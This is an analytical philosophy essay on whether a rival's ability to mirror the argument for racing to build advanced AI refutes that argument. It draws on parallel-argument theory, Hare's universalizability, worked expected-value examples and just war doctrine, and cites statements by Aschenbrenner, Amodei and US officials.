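# Does a rival's ability to make the same argument refute the case for racing?

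## The case for racing a rival and its mirror image

The racing argument is that a country or company should hurry to build advanced AI because a worse rival would otherwise get there first. Many of the people who make it grant that hurrying raises the chance of accidents and misuse, but they think losing to that rival would be worse. The rivals are usually the United States and China, though people at AI companies reason the same way about other companies. Critics reply that the rival can make the same argument with the names swapped, so the argument must be unsound. Whether this reply, called the mirror objection, works depends on the argument's premises and on what "unsound" means.

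### Validity, soundness and the lesser evil

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. Suppose a shopper reasons that every shop on Mill Street closes at six, that the bakery is on Mill Street, and that the bakery therefore closes at six. The argument is valid, but if the florist on Mill Street stays open until eight, the first premise is false and the argument is unsound. The bakery may still close at six. Showing that an argument is unsound therefore does not show that its conclusion is false, and a successful mirror objection would remove one reason for racing without ruling out others.

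The racing argument also rests on the lesser-evil principle, the moral rule that when every available option is bad, one ought to take the least bad. A surgeon acts on it when she amputates a gangrenous leg to save the patient's life, but she cannot appeal to it if she could have saved the leg with antibiotics, because a better option was available. Some moral traditions limit the principle by forbidding certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however bad the alternatives. That dispute is separate from the mirror objection, since someone who raises the objection can accept the principle in full, as the rival does.

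### The argument and its mirror

Let X be the party deciding whether to race, and Y its rival. The racing argument then runs:

1. Rival premise: Y is racing to build advanced AI and will go on whatever X does.
2. Stakes premise: Whoever gets there first gains decisive power over the others.
3. Comparison premise: Y's winning would be worse than X's winning.
4. Trade-off premise: X's racing makes Y's victory less likely by enough to outweigh the danger that racing adds.
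5. Alternatives premise: No other course open to X, such as an agreement with Y, does better than racing.
6. Lesser-evil principle: When every available option is bad, one ought to take the least bad.
7. Conclusion: X ought to race.

The argument is valid, setting ties aside. The trade-off premise is that racing is better than holding back, and the alternatives premise is that no other option is better than racing. The lesser-evil principle is that X ought to choose the best available option even if all of them are bad, so X ought to race. The rival, stakes and comparison premises are the reasons to believe the trade-off premise. If Y is not racing, there may be no victory for X to prevent. If coming first brings no decisive power, or if Y's victory would be no worse than X's, preventing Y's victory is worth little.

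A little arithmetic shows how demanding the trade-off premise is. Let p₀ be the chance that Y wins if X holds back, and p₁ the chance that Y wins if X races. Let L be how much worse Y's victory is than X's. Let d be the extra probability of a catastrophe for everyone that racing brings, and C how much worse that catastrophe is than X's victory. Racing is the better bet when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > d × C.

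Suppose, with invented figures, that racing cuts the chance of Y's victory from 70% to 30% and adds five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Since the 40-point reduction is eight times the five-point increase, racing is the better choice only if the catastrophe is less than eight times as bad as Y's victory. Someone who expects permanent tyranny from Y may think it is, but someone who takes the catastrophe to be human extinction may not. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) remark that extinction could be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, though their argument against racing doesn't rely on this.

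Exchanging the names gives the mirrored argument: X is racing and will continue whatever Y does; X's winning would be worse than Y's; Y's racing lowers X's chance of winning by enough to outweigh the added danger; Y has no better option; so Y ought to race. The stakes premise and the lesser-evil principle stay the same because neither names a party. The other four premises become new claims, and the comparison premise appears to become its opposite. The mirrored argument is as valid as the original because validity depends on form, and both arguments have the same form.

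The strongest version of the mirror objection goes beyond a charge of hypocrisy. Suppose an adviser in Beijing is sincere, intelligent and well informed, and believes every premise of the mirrored argument on grounds that look as good to him as his counterpart's grounds in Washington look to her. A Chinese victory and an American victory cannot each be worse than the other, so at least one of the two advisers has an unsound argument. Each is sure that it is the other. They cannot tell which of them is mistaken from the reasoning alone, because both reason the same way. If both governments follow their advisers, they produce the dangerous race that both regard as an evil, and the haste of each confirms the other's fears. The objector concludes that neither adviser has good enough grounds for gambling with everyone's lives. This objection combines complaints about truth, confidence and consequences,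 and an advocate of racing could answer one of them without answering the others.

### Who argues this way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the fullest statements of the case in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He supports the stakes premise with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of two or three decades destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. He supports the comparison premise with the record of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), including the detention of a million Uyghurs, and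 the prospect of a dictator whose robot police and soldiers never rebel. He supports the alternatives premise by calling the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side would gain too much by breaking out of it.

His rival premise is weaker than it sounds. Writing in 2024, he predicted a Chinese race to superintelligence, "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and advised Americans to plan on it, but he did not report that one was under way. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans across all cognitive work.) His trade-off premise is also unusual. He regards a close race as the most dangerous situation, and wants a two-year lead so that the leader can slow down at critical moments. On his account, racing lowers the danger if it produces such a lead, but he concedes that with a lead of only two months, "we have no margin at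 all for safety".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a more guarded view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, secure its own supply chain and keep chips from its adversaries. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he argued that if all companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way of persuading them to stop. He also admits a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI safely and staying ahead. To resolve it, he would deny China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic hoped for a lead of 12 to 24 months and warned that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without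 prudent testing.

The US government has openly adopted the language of racing. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, with "Winning the Race" on its cover. In his opening statement, President Trump argues that American dominance is a national security imperative because "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies". The plan's first measure is removing "Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", though later measures include investing in methods for understanding and controlling AI.

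In 2026 officials stated the stakes premise in about its strongest possible form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*. In September he told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026). It is probably unwise to take this remark literally, which would make L so large that hardly any added danger could outweigh it. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, placed it in the run-up to talks with Beijing, when ministers have reasons to sound fierce. By November Bessent was describing a US-China dialogue in which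 the two governments would compare ways of testing advanced models and communicate about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. An official can evidently favour some cooperation and keep racing, so talks of this kind don't undermine the alternatives premise.

Bessent doesn't weigh the danger of racing against the danger of losing in any of these remarks. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made a similar comparison in a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Alignment means, roughly, that AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Hegseth was writing about how fast the armed forces should adopt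 AI, though, not about whether anyone should hurry to build AGI, so his claim is close to the trade-off premise but not the same.

### Four assumptions behind racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the position in order to attack it. They define it as the view that a "contextually relevant actor", most often the US government, should race to AGI, which is useful because it doesn't specify the actor. An actor races, in their sense, if its main aim in frontier AI is to speed up its own development and reach AGI before the others. It should therefore avoid anything that slows its own work and try to slow its competitors. Amodei accepts the second priority but only part of the first, since he also wants regulation at home. It is fairer to call him an advocate of staying ahead than of speed above all else.

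They find four assumptions behind the view:

- AGI, or some comparably powerful AI, is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, which they define, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as an advantage large enough for complete world domination.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
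- Some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

The assumption about feasibility is background to the whole debate. The assumption about decisive advantage is the stakes premise, and the one about security and prosperity is the comparison premise in a national form. The assumption about other racers is weaker than the rival premise, because a rival who is likely to race might still be open to persuasion. This difference matters to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race but think such certainty implausible. The four assumptions don't address the balance of risks or other options. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, advocates partly fill this gap by arguing that safety research needs more capable systems to study, so slowing down would slow safety research too.

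Some advocates of staying ahead don't assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage. Anthropic warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won, and expects a continuing contest instead. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an early case for competing with China, compare AI to the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which neither side could secure an irreversible edge. They still want the United States to be ahead at every moment, since a temporary Chinese lead might tempt Beijing to move against Taiwan. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count this as racing. They point out that there is no GDP race, because there is no point at which someone has won it. If losses are recoverable, the stakes premise is weaker and L is smaller, so an advocate can justify less danger.

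### Worse for whom?

The comparison premise needs to specify for whom the outcome would be "worse". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two versions of the case. In the self-interested version, a nation should race because racing serves that nation. In the moral version, it should race because its victory would be much better for the world. They argue against the self-interested version, which they consider less demanding, and hold that the same arguments undermine the moral one.

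Senator Jim Banks of Indiana gave the self-interested version of the argument in March 2026, when he said that if the Chinese win "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). The Chinese version is that an American victory would be worse for China. The two claims can both be true, just as two bidders can each be worse off if the other gets the house. A critic therefore needs a different objection, such as the danger that racing poses to the racer.

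The contradiction that the imagined adviser in Beijing relied on arises only in the moral version of the argument. Amodei wants democracies ahead partly "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries", so the people he hopes to benefit include China's own citizens. He is ranking outcomes by how good they are for everyone. The mirrored claim is that an American victory would be worse for everyone by the same standard, so the two claims cannot both be true. An advocate of the moral version therefore has to explain why the rival is the one who is wrong. A writer in Current Affairs mocks Amodei's entente as a scheme in which "We (the Good Democracies) must stop Them (the Bad Autocracies)", and the joke works because anyone can say "we" and "them".

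An advocate could avoid the objection by appealing only to self-interest, but the danger of a race falls on Kenyans and Brazilians as well as on Americans and Chinese. The claim that racing is better for the world might answer a Kenyan who asks why she should bear that risk, but the claim that it serves American interests does not. Perhaps for this reason, advocates shift between the two claims. Banks, who had warned of domination in March, spoke in June of "a moral race for our country". Aschenbrenner sees the difficulty and denies that his worry is just that "our values are better". He writes that he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and trusts institutions that can correct their mistakes. He is trying to find a reason the rival cannot simply copy, and whether he succeeds depends on how the two political systems actually behave.

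### Could argue and does argue

"The rival can make the same argument" could mean that the rival *could* make it or that the rival *does*. The rival almost always could, because anyone can swap two names in a sentence. A burglar could borrow a fire crew's case for breaking down a door. Saying that the rival does make the argument is a claim about what the people in charge of its AI policy believe, and it needs evidence.

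If China's leaders do believe the mirrored argument, Americans have some reason to doubt the comparison premise, because informed people have considered the same question and reached the opposite verdict. But a critic who makes this point also supports the rival premise, because leaders who believe the argument are probably racing. If China's leaders do not believe it, the sincere adviser in Beijing is only a thought experiment, but the critic can object more directly that there may be no race to win.

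Western observers tend to doubt, with some reservations, that China is racing for AGI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they want AI throughout the economy and care less about reaching AGI first. In the same conversation, David Edelman says the idea of a race is "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America, where he thinks it largely serves to rationalize policy after the fact. Statements by Chinese officials and scholars are better evidence than either man's impression.

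The case of companies requires less speculation. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group, such as their company, had better be the one to build it. Amodei makes the related premise about rivals explicit, writing that if any one company held back, its competitors would get there "nearly as fast". If people at several companies reason this way, each of them already hears the same argument from a competitor.

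## What a parallel argument can and cannot refute

A parallel argument repeats someone's reasoning with the names swapped, as when someone in Beijing makes a Washington adviser's own case for racing. People used such arguments long before AI, for instance against governments that each claimed a just cause in the same war. In the seventeenth century, Pierre Bayle used one against Christians who claimed a right to persecute because they had the true religion. Some parallels refute the argument they copy and others don't, depending mainly on whether the parallel's own premises are true.

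### Copying the form of an argument

In refutation by logical analogy, a critic builds a second argument with the same form as the original but with plainly true premises and a plainly false conclusion. A valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, so the form must be invalid, and the original argument fails if it relies on that form alone.

Notes for logic students at Lander University give an example. A psychologist argues that some procrastinators are lazy and no self-actualized people are lazy, so some self-actualized people are not procrastinators. To test this argument, a student first replaces the groups in the conclusion to make it false, as in "some dogs are not animals". She makes the same replacements in the premises, using "dogs" for "self-actualized people" and "animals" for "procrastinators". Then she looks for a replacement for "lazy" that makes both premises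 true. "Cats" works, because some animals are cats and no dogs are cats. The psychologist's argument is therefore invalid, since an argument of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion.

The technique fails against other arguments, such as this one: all salmon are fish, and all fish have gills, so all salmon have gills. Someone might object that you could just as well argue that all dolphins are fish, and all fish have gills, so all dolphins have gills. This argument has the same form, and its conclusion is false because dolphins have lungs. But the false conclusion comes from the false premise that dolphins are fish, so the objection doesn't weaken the salmon argument. Choosing a different animal wouldn't help, because the salmon argument is valid and a valid argument can't be refuted this way.

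An advocate of racing will say that the mirrored argument, like the one about dolphins, keeps some of the original's premises but replaces a true one with a false one. Her critic has to show that the mirrored argument is more like the one about cats.

### Arguments that stand or fall together

Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, describe such a critic as arguing about arguments. On their account, the critic claims that one argument's premises support its conclusion in a certain way because of its form. He then claims that a second argument has the same form and infers that its premises support its conclusion in the same way, so the two arguments are good or bad together.

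Woods and Hudak think this move is most useful in a stand-off, where each side finds the other's premises irrelevant or question-begging. Their main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion after rape. Thomson asks her readers to imagine waking up to find that kidnappers have connected their kidneys to a dying violinist, who will need the connection for months or years. She expects readers to agree that they may disconnect themselves, and argues that the same holds for the pregnancy. A comparison like this can end a stand-off if both sides agree that the two arguments are alike and also agree on whether the comparison argument is a good one. (Woods and Hudak themselves doubt that the violinist is enough like a pregnancy.)

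The two advisers can agree that their arguments are alike, but the adviser in Beijing still accepts the mirrored argument and the adviser in Washington still doesn't. Woods and Hudak note that in simple cases an argument's form settles its validity "but not soundness". So the Washington adviser must grant that China would be right to race if the mirrored premises were true, but she needn't grant that they are true.

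In a debate, a parallel argument can also expose an inconsistency in an opponent's beliefs. Juthe (2008) explains in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* that this works only if the opponent accepts the parallel's premises but rejects its conclusion, because she is then treating two similar arguments differently. The American adviser can consistently reject the mirror argument's conclusion because she rejects the premise that an American victory would be worse.

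The racing argument also weighs one danger against another, and Alhambra (2022), in *Argumentation by Analogy and Weighing of Reasons*, argues that Woods and Hudak's account struggles with weighing. He discusses an exchange in which the secretary general of NATO urged European governments not to use the economic crisis as an excuse to cut defence, because Europe had to be ready for new conflicts. Miguel Pasquau replied that for the same reason they should not cut education, because Europe had to be ready for a globalized economy. A reader might accept the parallel but think that controlling the deficit matters more than education. As Alhambra reads Woods and Hudak, their account makes this reader inconsistent, because she accepts that the education argument is good and its premises are true but rejects its conclusion.

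Alhambra thinks there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. In his view, a consideration that supports a conclusion about defence also supports the parallel conclusion about education, but a stronger consideration may still outweigh it. A critic who wants to carry over the overall verdict has to show that the reasons have the same relative strength in both cases.

An American who says that a worse rival gives her country a reason to race must accept that a worse rival would give China a reason too. Whether that reason would be strong enough depends on the numbers. In the invented figures used earlier, American racing cut China's chance of winning from 70% to 30% and added five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Ignoring ties, the United States therefore wins 70% of the time when both race. Suppose it would win 80% of the time if China held back, so that Chinese racing cuts the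 American chance by only ten points. Suppose also that Chinese racing adds the same five points of danger, and that each government thinks a catastrophe four times as bad as losing. The added danger then counts for as much as a 20-point drop in the chance of winning. Racing is worth it for the United States, which gains 40 points, but not for China, which gains ten. The trade-off premise therefore holds only for the United States, even though neither government is worse than its rival. Other figures would favour China, so a critic who claims parity has to compare the quantities as well as the wording.

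### Gaunilo's island and proving too much

A parallel argument can be convincing even when nobody can say what is wrong with the original. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. He reasoned that if God existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater, namely such a being existing in reality as well. That would contradict the definition, so God must exist in reality.

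Gaunilo, a monk and contemporary of Anselm's, replied by describing a Lost Island that surpasses every other land in riches and delights. If the island existed only in the mind, any real land would be better, so by Anselm's reasoning the island must exist too. Gaunilo wrote that it would be foolish to offer this proof or to accept it.

Speaks (2006), in *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm*, compares Gaunilo's argument with Anselm's line by line. He points out that even if the parallel is exact, it shows only that Anselm went wrong somewhere, and finding the mistake takes further work. Bertrand Russell similarly observed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* notes, that it is much easier to be persuaded that ontological arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them.

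Philosophers say that an argument like Anselm's "proves too much" if the same reasoning would also establish something absurd. A critic of racing might make this charge against an argument that implies every government should race. But the charge works only if both sides reject the further conclusion. Almost everyone agrees that nobody can prove an island into existence, but some people in Beijing may already believe that China ought to race. The critic would have to show separately that this conclusion is false and that the premises leading to it are true.

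Speaks gives Anselm's defenders two possible replies. They could say that Anselm's argument is valid and Gaunilo's is invalid, which Speaks finds implausible because the logic looks the same. Or they could find a premise that is true of God and false of the island. For example, the idea of a greatest possible being might make sense while the idea of a greatest possible island does not, perhaps because any island could have one more beach. Anselm's defenders have to search for such a difference. Advocates of racing already have one in the comparison premise, though they still have to show that the premise is true.

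### Three ways the mirror could refute the case for racing

The rival's argument would refute the case for racing if it showed that the form the two arguments share is invalid, that a premise they share is false, or that the premises of the case for racing are no better supported than the rival's.

The full argument is valid when all its premises are stated, so a parallel argument cannot show a flaw in its form. But a parallel can show that the short versions people use in conversation are invalid. "Somebody is going to build it, so it had better be us" has the same form as a passer-by's reasoning that somebody is going to steal an unlocked bicycle, so it had better be him. Even if he is right that somebody will steal it, he still shouldn't take it. The short version needs at least the further premise that others would do more harm with the technology. People at AI companies who argue only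 that superintelligence is inevitable are open to this objection until they supply the missing premises, which they then have to defend.

The case for racing and the rival's version of it both rely on the lesser-evil principle and on the premise that coming first brings decisive power. If that premise is false, both arguments are unsound. But showing that it's false takes evidence about how much power a lead in AI brings, not just a swap of names, and a critic who has that evidence doesn't need the rival's version.

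Sometimes, though, a parallel does cast doubt on a shared premise. In Juthe's example, David Hume argued that when we look at a table we see only an image in the mind, because what we see seems to shrink as we walk away and the real table doesn't shrink. On one reconstruction, Hume assumes that anything we are directly aware of is the way it appears. The philosopher Michael Huemer replied that what we see also appears to be the real table, so on the same assumption it must be the real table. The two conclusions are incompatible and the arguments' other premises look safe, so the shared assumption is probably false.

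The mirror objection doesn't fit this pattern very well. "The United States ought to race" and "China ought to race" don't contradict each other, so holding both gives no reason to doubt the stakes premise or the lesser-evil principle. In the moral version of the case, the two comparison premises do contradict each other, but that casts doubt only on those premises.

The two arguments might also share an unstated premise. Juthe holds that a parallel can expose such a premise before anyone can put it into words. A likely candidate here is that a government that sincerely believes its rival is worse may act on that belief. Both governments could meet this condition at once, and so could any sincere tyrant, so an advocate who relies on it proves too much. She can avoid the problem by requiring that the rival's victory actually be worse, but then her sincerity no longer helps her and she has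 to produce evidence.

A parallel argument is most likely to weaken the original here, because it can show that a kind of evidence is worthless. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, discusses Norman Podhoretz's argument that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, since nearly all heroin addicts began by smoking it. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts began by drinking water. Govier thinks the reply works even if Podhoretz was only inferring a probable cause from a correlation, because the same kind of correlation would show that water leads to heroin. Marijuana might still lead to heroin, but Podhoretz would need better evidence for it.

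Some support for the comparison premise fails in the same way. An American might cite her leaders' statements that they will use AI for the good of humanity, but Chinese leaders can say the same. Hume used this technique in his *Dialogues*. In Juthe's retelling, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine and so probably had a designer, and Philo answers that it also resembles a plant and so probably grew from a seed. If the two resemblances are about equally good, neither argument should convince anyone. Similarly, if the American and Chinese evidence is equally weak, it gives no reason to favor the American premise, though one side's victory could still be worse than the other's.

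Other evidence no longer holds when the countries' names are swapped. The adviser in Beijing can't turn Aschenbrenner's point about the Uyghurs into evidence against the United States by replacing "Chinese" with "American". He can cite American wrongs, but that is new evidence, and someone then has to compare the two countries' records.

### Reasons without proper names

The philosopher R. M. Hare offers a way to tell which comparison premises depend only on the names. He held that anyone who makes a moral judgment is committed to a principle that refers to no particular individual. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains, the fact that you are you and I am I cannot alone justify judging us differently. The principle can still be narrow. "Always give true evidence on oath" covers far fewer occasions than "always tell the truth", but Hare counts both as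 universal because neither names anyone.

His example is a chain of debts. A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to imprison debtors to make them pay. If B just decides to put A in prison, we may have no argument against him. If B says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to the principle that creditors in his position ought to imprison their debtors. C is in the same position toward B, so B would have to agree to go to prison himself, and he probably won't.

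An American who says only that her country intends to win is like B when he just decides, since she has made no moral claim to test. If she says that every country ought to put its own people first, she passes the test, but she gives China the same permission. The moral version of the racing argument is easier to refute. Suppose she says that a Chinese victory would be worse for the world, and her only reason is that the Chinese are not us. Without the names, her principle is that the world does worse when any country other than the speaker's wins. By that principle, a Chinese victory is worse when she is speaking, and an American victory is worse when the adviser in Beijing is speaking. These can't both be true, so the principle can't support her premise.

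She could say instead that the world does worse if the winner's rulers face no independent courts, no free press and no elections they might lose. This principle names no country, and it ranks the two victories the same way in Washington and in Beijing. If she is right about which government faces these limits, swapping the names makes a premise false, as with the dolphins. Aschenbrenner's appeal to institutions that can correct their mistakes is this kind of reason. Hare would still ask what she would say if the positions were reversed. If the United States lost its courts and elections and its rival acquired them, her principle would favour the rival, and if she can't accept that, she was relying on the names.

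People can get around the ban on names by describing a country so closely that only one fits. A principle that favours federal republics with fifty states names no country, but it is obviously meant to favour the United States. Hare answered that the speaker must be willing to accept the principle whatever her position, even if she lived in a country with a different number of states. Most people would then drop the principle, but the person Hare called a fanatic is so devoted to an ideal that he would accept being its victim. Hare later argued that fanatics give too little weight to the interests they would have as victims, but many philosophers doubted that he could derive such a strong conclusion from the meaning of "ought".

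A critic might also insist that the advocate state her principle completely, with every exception, before she treats the two countries differently. Guarini (2001), in *On the Limits of the Woods-Hudak Reconstruction of Analogical Argument*, gives a good reason to think this is unfair. He changes Thomson's story so that the person connected to the violinist is his brother Jack, who promised to help, took a large fee in advance and then disconnected himself. Doctors reconnect him by force. Jack's case meets every condition that Woods and Hudak listed for the original, yet it isn't obvious that he may leave. One can add a condition to exclude him, but other cases may then require more conditions, perhaps without end. Guarini concludes that people can reasonably treat two cases differently without having a complete rule.

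The advocate may therefore cite limits on rulers even if she hasn't decided what to say about an elected government that ignores its courts. But she does have to name some relevant difference, because the adviser in Beijing could also claim that one must exist. He might also name one, arguing that the world does worse if the winner is the country more willing to fight wars abroad. Like hers, this principle names no particular country. The advisers would then disagree about which feature matters more and which country has each one, and they would need evidence about how the two governments behave.

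## Whether both sides' arguments can be sound at once

Suppose advisers in Washington and Beijing each state their argument for racing in full, without relying on the countries' names. If all the premises on both sides can be true together, the fact that both can make the argument doesn't show that either has made a mistake. Otherwise, at least one of the arguments is unsound. Whether the premises can all be true together depends mainly on whether the advisers rank outcomes on the same scale.

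### Going through the premises

The rival premise, that the other side is racing and will continue whatever we do, can be true of both countries. Each may be determined to race regardless of the other. But the premise is false of both if each is racing only because the other is, since each would then stop if the other did. So if an American says publicly that the US is racing only because China is, she is telling Beijing that the rival premise in China's own argument is false.

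The stakes premise and the lesser-evil principle are the same in both arguments, so each is true in both or false in both.

The two arguments can conflict over the comparison premise. In the moral version of the case, the advisers judge both parties' claims on a shared scale, meaning a single ranking of outcomes, so their comparison premises can't both be true. Both can be false, though, because the two victories might be equally bad. In the self-interested version, the advisers use party-relative scales, where each party gives extra weight to its own people or values, so both premises can be true.

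In most cases, the trade-off premise holds for a country only if the comparison premise does. If racing adds danger, it is worthwhile only if it prevents something worse than the country's own victory, and on a shared scale this can be true for at most one country. An exception would be racing that makes the world safer, as Aschenbrenner hopes it will by producing a long lead. On his account, however, this exception can't apply to both countries, because a trailing country that races shortens the leader's lead.

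The alternatives premise can be true for both sides if neither has a good alternative to racing. It can also be false for both. An agreement between two countries is available to both or to neither, so if both would rank a workable agreement above racing, neither has a sound argument for racing.

On a shared scale, then, at most one of the two arguments is sound, and perhaps neither is. On party-relative scales both can be.

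### A worked example

Some invented figures show how strong the comparison premise must be. On a scale shared by two parties, A and B, a catastrophe for everyone has a value of 0, A's victory 60, and B's victory 40.

If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and if they avoid it, each is equally likely to win. If only one races, the risk is 10%, and barring catastrophe the racer has a 90% chance of winning. If neither races, the risk is 5%, and each is again equally likely to win. To get the expected value of each situation, we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. When only A races, for example, A wins 81% of the time and B wins 9%, so the expected value is 0.81 × 60 + 0.09 × 40 = 52.2. The last column of the table shows the results if the victories are worth 55 and 45 instead.

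| Who races | Catastrophe | A wins | B wins | Expected value (A 60, B 40) | Expected value (A 55, B 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| Only A | 10% | 81% | 9% | 52.2 | 48.6 |
| Only B | 10% | 9% | 81% | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Neither | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5 | 47.5 |

With the values of 60 and 40, if B is racing and won't stop, A gets 40 by racing and 37.8 by holding back, so A should race. If A is racing and won't stop, B gets, on the same scale, 40 by racing and 52.2 by holding back, because B's racing doubles the risk of catastrophe and makes the better victory less likely. Only A's argument is sound, even if B's adviser is just as sincere and has copied A's reasoning line by line.

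If A's victory is worth 55 and B's is worth 45, A's victory is still better, but when B races, A gets only 40 by racing and 41.4 by holding back. Neither side's argument is sound, although A's premise that its victory is better than B's is true.

To find the point where the verdict changes, let A's victory be worth a and B's be worth b. Against a racing B, A should race when

0.4a + 0.4b > 0.09a + 0.81b,

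which simplifies to 0.31a > 0.41b. A's victory has to be worth about 1.32 times as much as B's. If the two values add up to 100, the gap between them must exceed about 13.9 points. With any smaller gap, in either direction, both advisers can go on making the argument and both will be wrong.

In this example, B's racing weakens A's case for racing, although advocates usually present a rival's racing as the reason for their own. If B held back, A would need a gap of only about 6.9 points to justify racing, because A's racing would then add five percentage points of danger instead of ten. With values of 55 and 45, A should race if B holds back (48.6 against 47.5) but hold back if B races. Other figures would reverse this, for instance if B had almost no chance of winning when it held back. Published game models of an AI race let each side respond to the other, whereas this example holds the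 rival's choice fixed to test one argument at a time.

Even at 60 and 40, A's argument succeeds by only 2.2 points, and many ethicists would ask for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), philosophers who think we may harm innocent people as the lesser evil usually require the good to substantially outweigh the harm. In the standard example, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one workman. The workman hasn't lost his right not to be killed, so saving a slightly larger number might not justify killing him. If people outside A and B have a similar right not to have others gamble with their lives, A's victory would have to be better by considerably more than 13.9 points.

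### When each side uses its own scale

Now suppose each party values its own victory at 60 and the other's at 40. A's figures stay the same, and B's are identical with the letters swapped. If its rival races, each party gets 40 by racing and 37.8 by holding back. Both trade-off premises are true, and if no better option is available, both arguments are sound.

Yet each party would get 47.5, by its own estimate, if neither raced. Two governments can therefore reason correctly and still end up with an outcome that both rank below joint restraint. Whether their arguments are sound depends on whether they could have achieved that restraint. If they could have signed an agreement and relied on it, the alternatives premise is false for both.

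Values like these could arise because each government gives its own people more weight. Suppose A and B have equal populations, and the winner's people get lives worth 80 on average while the loser's people get lives worth 20. Someone who counts everybody equally values either country's victory at 50. On that scale, racing against a racing rival yields 40 and holding back yields 45, so neither country should race. If each government instead counts its own people twice, its own victory is worth (2 × 80 + 20) ÷ 3 = 60 and its rival's is worth (2 × 20 + 80) ÷ 3 = 40. This change in weighting alone makes both arguments sound. A smaller weight would also be enough, as long as each government counts one citizen as a little more than 1.6 foreigners.

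The Kenyan who asked why she should bear the risk of a race has no reason to accept this. Suppose her life would be worth 50 whichever side won. Given the risk, its expected value is 40 if both sides race, 45 if one does and 47.5 if neither does. Both governments' arguments may be sound on their own scales, but she would still be right to want both to stop.

Is it legitimate for a government to count its own people more heavily? Most people think parents may favour their own children to some extent, and some philosophers think that each of us may likewise give extra weight to our own life in self-defence. In a well-known case by Robert Nozick, the wind blows someone down a well towards a person trapped at the bottom. Neither has done anything wrong. The falling person would survive the landing but crush the trapped person, who can survive only by vaporizing the falling person with a ray gun.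 On these philosophers' view, the trapped person may shoot, but the falling person may shoot back for the same reason, so each is justified in killing the other.

Such permissions are hard to limit. Critics ask why someone who may kill an innocent person to save himself may not also trample innocent people blocking his escape, or eat a baby to avoid starving. Defenders have proposed further principles to exclude these cases. A government that relies on partiality has the same problem, because it puts the Kenyan's life at risk even though the Kenyan threatens nobody.

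Partiality of this kind also shows at most that a country *may* race, since someone who may favour her own interests doesn't have to. The racing argument is supposed to show that a country *ought* to race. To show that, an advocate has to establish that the country has a duty to protect its people, and that this duty is strong enough to outweigh the danger to everyone else.

### Wars that both sides called just

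Theologians and lawyers argued about whether two enemies can both be right long before AI. Around 1539 the Spanish theologian Francisco de Victoria (usually spelled Vitoria), in *On the Indians, or on the Law of War*, denied that a war could be just on both sides, except where one side was ignorant of the truth. He thought the only just cause for starting a war was a wrong the other side had already done. *Ius in bello podľa Francisca de Vitoriu* (Vyšný, 2025) describes the wronged ruler in this theory as a judge over the side that did the harm. Two rulers can't both be the innocent judge in the same quarrel.

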